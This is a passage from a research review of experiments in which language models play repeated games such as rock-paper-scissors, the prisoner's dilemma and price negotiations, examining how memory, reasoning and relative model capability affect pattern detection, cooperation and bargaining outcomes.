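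The method works only if the model does the arithmetic correctly, which models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail to do. It also needs sampling or some other source of randomness, because a deterministic model given the same prompt in every round would write the same string and make the same move each time.

### Finding a simple rule

One of the simplest reactive opponents in rock-paper-scissors copies the player's last move, which takes three states. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), people readily exploited this bot, but an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse than chance against it. The agent formed explicit hypotheses about its opponent and often concluded that the bot was playing the move that beats the agent's last one. Under that hypothesis, an agent that has just played rock expects paper and plays scissors, but the bot plays rock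 and wins. GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning was the only variant that scored above chance against this bot.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play 50-round matches against two bots, three times each. The first bot usually repeats its move after a win, and after a loss it usually switches to the move that beats its own last one. The second bot usually repeats its move after a loss, and after a win it usually switches to the move that its last one beats. Each bot follows its rule 80% of the time and plays at random after a tie. The table shows how many more rounds the player won than the bot, on average per match:

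| Player | Against the bot that repeats after a win | Against the bot that repeats after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Human subjects | +2.0 | +6.4 |

A player who knew the rule could average about +30 against either bot, and nobody came close. The models' better results against the first bot may not show any learning either, because a fixed habit could produce them. After a loss, many of the models usually switched to the move that their last one beats. For example, a model that has just lost with scissors against rock then plays paper. This wins against the first bot, which usually repeats rock, but loses to the second, which usually switches to scissors, and the model can lose the same way in the next round. People changed their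 habits to suit the second bot, but the models hardly did.

The two models trained for long reasoning, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had no clear advantage, though the individual scores are uncertain because each pairing played only three matches. The models had enough memory to predict both bots, which base their next move on the last round alone.

Later models do much better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared four models with 411 people in 300-round matches against 15 bots. In 90% of rounds, some bots follow a fixed rule based on recent play. Others use patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one and play to beat it. Against the fixed-rule bots, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mostly because they found the patterns sooner; people eventually reached similar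 win rates. The weaker model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the match went on. The people and all four models were close to chance against the most complex of the fixed-rule bots, and all found the adaptive bots harder to beat.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had a program search for short models of the players' behaviour, to see what the players might be tracking. The best short models for people and for GPT OSS 120B count only how often the opponent plays each move, which takes three numbers. For the Gemini models, the program found a 3 × 3 table that counts the opponent's moves separately for each previous move, and for GPT 5.1 it found a 3 × 3 × 3 table. These short models predict the players' moves well, though the language models may work differently inside. They suggest why stronger language models win more often, and they show that little memory is involved, since even the 27 counts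 in the largest table are tiny compared with a context window.

### When a longer record doesn't help

In theory, more memory never hurts a player in a zero-sum game, but it can hurt a language model. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models records of rock-paper-scissors matches and a list of the strategies that might have produced them. Sixteen of these strategies choose each move with fixed probabilities. In the basic version, the other three respond to the opponent's last move with the same move, the move that beats it or the move that loses to it.

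These three rules always prescribe different moves, so a single round after the first is enough to tell them apart. A standard statistical method correctly identified every strategy on the list from records of 100 rounds. The language models made mistakes at that length, and most did worse as the record grew to 1,000. The full record fit in their context windows, so the problem was extracting the rule from it.

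Reasoning helped the models apply a rule. In a related test, they had to predict a player's next move from the true record. GPT-5 was right 82.5% of the time and the smaller GPT-5-mini 54.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93.3% with reasoning and 52.5% without it. Rules that depend on longer stretches of play were harder, even when the prompt stated them. In a one-player version, performance dropped sharply for most models when the next symbol depended on the last eight. A method that simply counted what had followed each stretch of symbols declined much less.

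An agent that can write and run code could do that count, or apply the statistical method, in a few lines of code. The results therefore apply to models that have to read the record themselves. An agent with a code tool might still not use it, as several of Foster's models did not use the random-number tool.

### Acting on what the model has found

An attacker who has found the pattern still has to play the best reply to it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested this step with three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models played repeated games with two actions and randomly drawn payoffs against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The games weren't generally zero-sum, but finding the best reply to an opponent who doesn't react is the same problem an attacker faces in the last step.

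The researchers trained a linear formula to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal activations just before it chose. A player who chose the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, such a player would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement from random choice to optimal play, compared with 34.4% for the model itself.

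The estimate is not very sophisticated, since a formula based directly on the record did nearly as well. In about half of all games with randomly drawn payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does, so the player doesn't need an estimate. The models therefore missed payoffs that required little or no inference. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed their moves but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. However, the models had to answer with a single letter, and the gap might be smaller if they could reason first.

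A language model can score higher when its prompt links prediction to action. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a 150-round inspection game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. An algorithm that adapted to the employee's moves played the employer. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 switched between working and shirking in only 4% of rounds and averaged 18.5 points. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice in each round and matched its move to that prediction, it averaged 27.8 points, about as many as human subjects.

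Better prediction explains only part of this effect. With the same prompt, the DeepSeek model's score rose from 18.0 to 25.1 points although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 14.2 to 22.4 although its predictions were worse than chance. Both models had begun to vary their moves, so they probably gained by giving the employer less of a pattern to exploit.

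Sohail and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors, in blocks of 40 rounds, to test players against bots that reason about them to different depths. A level-0 bot doesn't model the player. A level-1 bot predicts the player's next move from earlier ones, and a level-2 bot expects the player to be predicting its moves in the same way. GPT-5 scored higher than people and the DeepSeek model at every level. The other players did worse against deeper bots, but GPT-5 did better, gaining about 0.06 points per round with each level. This is possibly because a deeper bot still follows a fixed rule, and a player who works out that rule can predict the bot. The theory recommends randomizing to prevent this, but none of the three bots does so.

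### Stronger against weaker models

Bots let researchers measure each skill separately, but a direct match between a stronger and a weaker model would test both at once. Such matches exist, but none settles the question. Zheng and colleagues had six models play each other for 50 rounds at a time, but they reported how the models played, not who won. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares models in direct matches of several games, including Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields. Those matches last one round, and even when the researchers run 300 rounds in a row, each model sees only the current one, so neither can learn the other's pattern or reveal its own over time.

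The separate experiments suggest that the result would depend on how the weaker model chooses its moves. If it chose them itself, it would probably repeat habits that a model at the level of GPT-5 could find within a few dozen rounds. If it took each move in rock-paper-scissors from a random-number tool, no opponent could do better than break even on average. The stronger model might be predictable too. GPT-5 and GPT 5.1 showed their strength against bots, and a score against a bot with a fixed rule doesn't measure how predictable the winner's own moves were.

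Stronger models have improved more clearly at finding patterns than at hiding their own. GPT-4o misread a bot that copied its last move, and within about a year GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were finding more complex rules faster than people. The newer models Foster tested still mostly picked the first option on a list when they weren't given a way to randomize. Foster didn't test whether they would also do this in a long match against an opponent that was visibly learning from their moves.

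## Memory and unequal capability when language models can gain by cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma and in bargaining, a player can do well without the other doing badly, and a stronger player can lose by provoking a weaker one or failing to reach a deal. Researchers have run two groups of experiments with language models in such games. The first varies how much of the game's history the models are given, or the game's expected length. The second sets stronger models against weaker ones, mostly in price negotiations.

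### Cooperation with a longer record

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play four social dilemmas with each other: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game (players pay into a shared pot) and the traveler's dilemma (players gain by undercutting each other's claims). They tested seven models with public weights and varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from none to 80. They ran each combination three times, for up to 500 rounds, and told the models that another round was very likely to follow, typically with a 99% chance.

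By their count, a longer record eroded cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models declined. The table shows how often each cooperated, in percent:

| Past rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 82 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 91 | 85 |
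| Each of the other five models | 3–54 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The low rates in the first column fit the theory, since a player who cannot see past rounds cannot reward or punish. Most of the evidence that memory harms cooperation comes from the other three games. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75% of the time with two rounds visible and 4% with 80. The count of 18 also includes much weaker cases, such as Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 38% to 35%.

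The decline in cooperation depends on what the record contains. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Liu and colleagues replaced all but the last two rounds with an invented history of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Having the models answer without reasoning first also generally reduced the decline. The largest difference was in Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it, but they had picked the game with the largest contrast for each model.

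They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. This raised its cooperation rate to at least 96% in every game when 80 rounds were visible. They concluded that looking ahead protects cooperation. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

A smaller experiment gave the players unequal memories. In the trust game, a Llama-4-Scout player that saw two rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner, which saw 80. In a three-player public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B player with the short record cooperated 33 points more often than its two partners with the long one. In a standard public goods game, whoever contributes less earns more than the others in the group, so the two players with more memory would have earned more than the one with less. A one-state machine that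 never contributes would have the same advantage, so it doesn't come from predicting the other players. The group also earned less in total than when everyone had a short record.

### Forgetting the past and losing count

Limited memory also helps players cooperate in the theorems on matches of known length, but for a different reason. In those matches, a small machine cooperates because it cannot count to the last round, when it would gain by defecting. Liu and colleagues' matches had no fixed last round. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, so permanent punishment can deter defection at ordinary payoffs, whether the players remember one round or many.

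In the theorems, a player can leave extra memory unused, but the models' moves changed because they were shown the extra text. Their behaviour is closer to the problem of errors, where one defection can set off a long series of retaliations. An old defection soon drops out of the record when only two rounds are visible, but with 80 it remains long after the players could have resumed cooperating.

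A fair test of the counting argument would announce the last round and make it hard to keep count. The available experiments announce the last round but don't make counting hard. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Some models cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Others still cooperated most of the time in round 10, whereas people usually do so only 10 to 20% of the time.

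The sudden drop in cooperation in the last round resembles the equilibrium in which backward induction stops after one step because one player's machine is too small to take the next. But any of these models can count to ten, so a lack of states cannot explain why they still cooperate in round 9. They may not reason back a second step, or they may expect their opponent not to. Fairness and mutual benefit appear in the reasoning of the models that cooperate to the end, which could reflect their training.

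Smaller models may not even defect in the last round, which is the first step of backward induction. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens, when the match had no fixed end, but it did not use backward induction when the end was fixed. Models smaller than that behaved the same way in both cases. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), however, an older model, Mixtral, defected in the last round of a three-round game, and its stated reason was that no rounds remained.

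Cooperation up to the last round means much less if the players don't know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95% through all 15 rounds of a match. The first version compared these rates with the prediction of backward induction. A corrected version points out that the comparison doesn't apply, because the prompt gave the current round number but not the total number of rounds.

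### How likely the match is to continue

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each round. They ran seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma that mixed language models with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and permanent punishment. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well received more copies in the next phase. The table shows how often the two models cooperated in three of the tournaments:

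| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The payoffs were the same as in Press and Dyson's simulations. Against an opponent that punishes defection permanently, a player who defects earns 5 points instead of 3 in that round, then 1 instead of 3 in each later round. Defecting therefore raises the player's expected total only if the expected number of further rounds is below one. That number is 9 when the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, 3 at 25% and one third at 75%. Gemini's switch to defection was therefore optimal in theory, while GPT-4o mini became more cooperative just when defection would have earned more.

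In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini was gone by the third phase and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places, but their average scores per move were close, at 2.17 and 2.21. GPT-4o mini's average comes only from the first two phases, when many cooperators remained, whereas Gemini's includes the later phases, when most of its opponents also defected.

The models wrote a short rationale before each of their nearly 32,000 moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of these rationales. Across all seven tournaments, some of which used older models, Google's Gemini models mentioned the match's length in about 94% of their rationales and OpenAI's models in 76%. Both companies' models discussed the opponent in about three quarters of their rationales. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini wrote in one rationale that the match would probably end, and then cooperated to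 try to build trust.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning shapes the models' decisions, but their data show only a correlation. They ran each tournament once, and the two classifiers agreed on only ten of the GPT-4o mini rationales sampled from the 75% tournament. Still, the difference in cooperation at 75% is too large to attribute to chance in a few moves. It cannot come from memory either, because both models saw the same record and most matches lasted one or two rounds. OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in every tournament, which suggests a general tendency, possibly produced by their training.

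The format of the prompt could also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a way to test this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers keep the payoffs fixed and vary the description of the player, the wording of the instructions and how the prompt presents past rounds, with 30 matches for each version.

### Recognizing a machine that could cooperate

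An attacker has to work out which machine it faces, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tests this in the prisoner's dilemma. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each of five simple opponents. It saw the last ten rounds, and the prompt said the match would probably continue. The researchers measured how probable the model considered each type of opponent at several points in its reasoning.

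The model usually recognized an opponent that always cooperates and learned to exploit it. In one match, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Against tit-for-tat, it ended nearly half of the rounds having misidentified its opponent, typically as one that always defects. In 95% of those rounds, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning.

The model could not have avoided part of this error with the information it had. Once the model defects in every round, tit-for-tat does too, and after ten such rounds the record no longer contains evidence that its opponent ever cooperated. A longer record would have preserved that evidence, so more memory might have supported cooperation in this case. The model could also have cooperated once to see whether its opponent responded.

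A model can also do well without recognizing its opponent. This model identified a randomly moving opponent only 26% of the time but gave the best move a probability of 87%, because defection is the best reply to random moves and the model also tends to defect when it is unsure. High scores against simple machines are therefore weak evidence that a model is predicting its opponent's moves.

### Stronger and weaker models at the bargaining table

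Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested six models in three bargaining games. In one, a seller who values an item at 40 negotiates with a buyer who values it at 60, so they have 20 units to divide. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. In another game, one player proposes how to divide a pot, usually of 100 units. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83 on average when it proposed to GPT-4.1 mini.

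Gemini succeeded even though its play was predictable in some ways. When it played against itself, the final price closely followed the opening price, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Gemini and Claude also tended to open with round numbers such as 50, whatever the item was worth to the seller. An opponent that learned these habits might have exploited them, but each game lasted only a few turns.

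In a larger test, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 real products. Stronger models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. In a separate test of six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger versions also did better in both roles.

The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model with GPT-3.5 as the buyer shifted the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model with GPT-3.5 as the seller shifted it by at most 2.6. The seller also had an informational advantage, because only it knew the wholesale cost.

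Zhu and colleagues describe these negotiations as zero-sum, which is true of the price once the two sides agree. But both sides lose if they fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed relatively few deals, which reduced its total profit as a seller. It was right to refuse some deals, since in one of the five test conditions the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost.

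### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a trial with real stakes. In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each a budget of $100 and let AI agents trade on their behalf without human intervention. It ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant was equally likely to be represented by Opus or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

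For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are statistically significant and amount to about an eighth of the average price of $20. Participants rated the deals the two models made as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could be due to chance.

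The participants carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs, so the comparison between the models comes from simulated trades. But they didn't know which run would count, and the goods and the prices they had in mind were real. A more serious problem is that the agents also chose whom to trade with. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding promising deals, the estimates may overstate the effect of its bargaining.

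Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. The choice of model mattered more than bargaining style in this trial.

### Capability, provider and patience

A stronger model from the same company may have an advantage that doesn't carry over to models from other companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit when two OpenAI models of unequal strength negotiated:

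| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 got a larger share than GPT-5-mini did in the same role against the same opponent. Its advantage ranged from 2.7 points when buying from GPT-5.2 to 14.4 points when selling to GPT-5.2. In negotiations between unequal models, GPT-5.2 also held out longer as a seller, for an average of 2.46 rounds compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini.

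This order did not hold between models from different companies. In negotiations between the companies' leading models, the shares were as follows. Qwen3-Max's share as a buyer can be calculated from the figures for the other two models.

| | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max was by far the weakest seller but a better buyer than GPT-5.2, so a single scale of bargaining strength cannot explain the results. Differences in how the companies trained their models could explain them, but Liang and Xu did not vary the training methods. They also gave every model similar instructions, and other prompts might change the ranking.

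Greater capability had a clearer effect on how much the two sides earned together. The leading models captured 98.9% of the possible joint profit, before any cost of delay, and the weakest group captured 91.0%. Models in the weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions forbade this. The leading models never did so when playing against themselves. Some of the weaker models' losses therefore come from miscalculating or not following instructions, and a stronger opponent can benefit from these mistakes without predicting anything.

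Patience, a number in the prompt that specified how much of its profit a player would keep after each round of delay, influenced the division most. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation and capability for 8%, or about 14% and 1% of the total variation.

The language two models bargain in can also affect the outcome. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games between different models in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. When one player proposed how to divide a pot, the other accepted 93% of the time in English and 84% in Gujarati, and first offers averaged 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. In the buyer-seller game, however, the language had no statistically significant effect on how the players divided the gains.

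### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, kept capability equal and varied only what each side knew. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. The scores below run from 0, where a side would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

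| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The sellers often named the buyer's priorities correctly in their reasoning, so they had taken in the information. But they tended to move their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return.

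Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by requiring both sides to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. The requirement didn't make the agreements more efficient, and among informed pairs more negotiations failed (20%, up from 13%). The main results held when they repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

The result resembles the finding that language models fail to play the best reply to an opponent whose habits they could estimate. But a list of preferences is less useful than a prediction of the next move. In matching pennies, a correct prediction gives the winning reply. A seller who knows that the buyer wants a red car must still work out how much the buyer would pay for it, and risks losing the sale by asking for more. Training to be helpful could also make a seller too accommodating. However, buyers running on the same model held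 back on terms they thought the seller valued, so this explanation requires the training to affect the two roles differently.

### Threats and fixed demands

In the theory, a larger machine can also gain because it could impose a harsher punishment. The comparable threat in bargaining is to walk away or delay. In Liang and Xu's experiment, both sides knew how much delay would cost each of them, and the models responded in the predicted direction. Buyers got 71% of the profit when the seller was the impatient side and 40% when the buyer was. The predicted shares were 91% and 13%, so the shift was only about 40% as large as predicted.

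Threats had even less effect in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which described one side as having a good or bad alternative to a deal, and little or much time. Three models reached the same median price whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and a fourth reached a slightly higher price when it was weak. Both sides would benefit from a price between $225,000 and $235,000, and most outcomes lay at one end or the other of that range. A punishment can change the terms only if the other side takes it into account, which these models largely failed to do.

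Conversely, the simpler player may gain by committing itself to a harsh demand, as in Gilboa and Samet's blackmail. The large influence of opening prices in several of these experiments is a different effect, because an opening price commits nobody and the other side can still refuse. Blackmail works because accepting the harsh terms is the other player's best reply, whereas a model that settles near the first number it sees may be giving up money for no reason.

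Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments come closer, because some of the fixed strategies do carry out their punishments. In the long matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22 points per match against a strategy that permanently punishes any defection, and 38 against a more forgiving strategy that repeats successful moves and changes unsuccessful ones. Gemini sometimes tried defecting, and the permanently punishing strategy then defected for the rest of the match. But that strategy requires only equal cooperation, and it too scores badly once the punishment begins.

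None of these experiments has the weaker side play a strategy, such as the 29-state machine or an extortionate strategy, that makes a fixed, uneven demand and backs it with a temporary punishment. Most of the negotiations are also single encounters of at most 10 to 30 rounds, too short for an opponent to learn to comply after being punished. In Liang and Xu's matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the stronger model was the one that gained by holding out.
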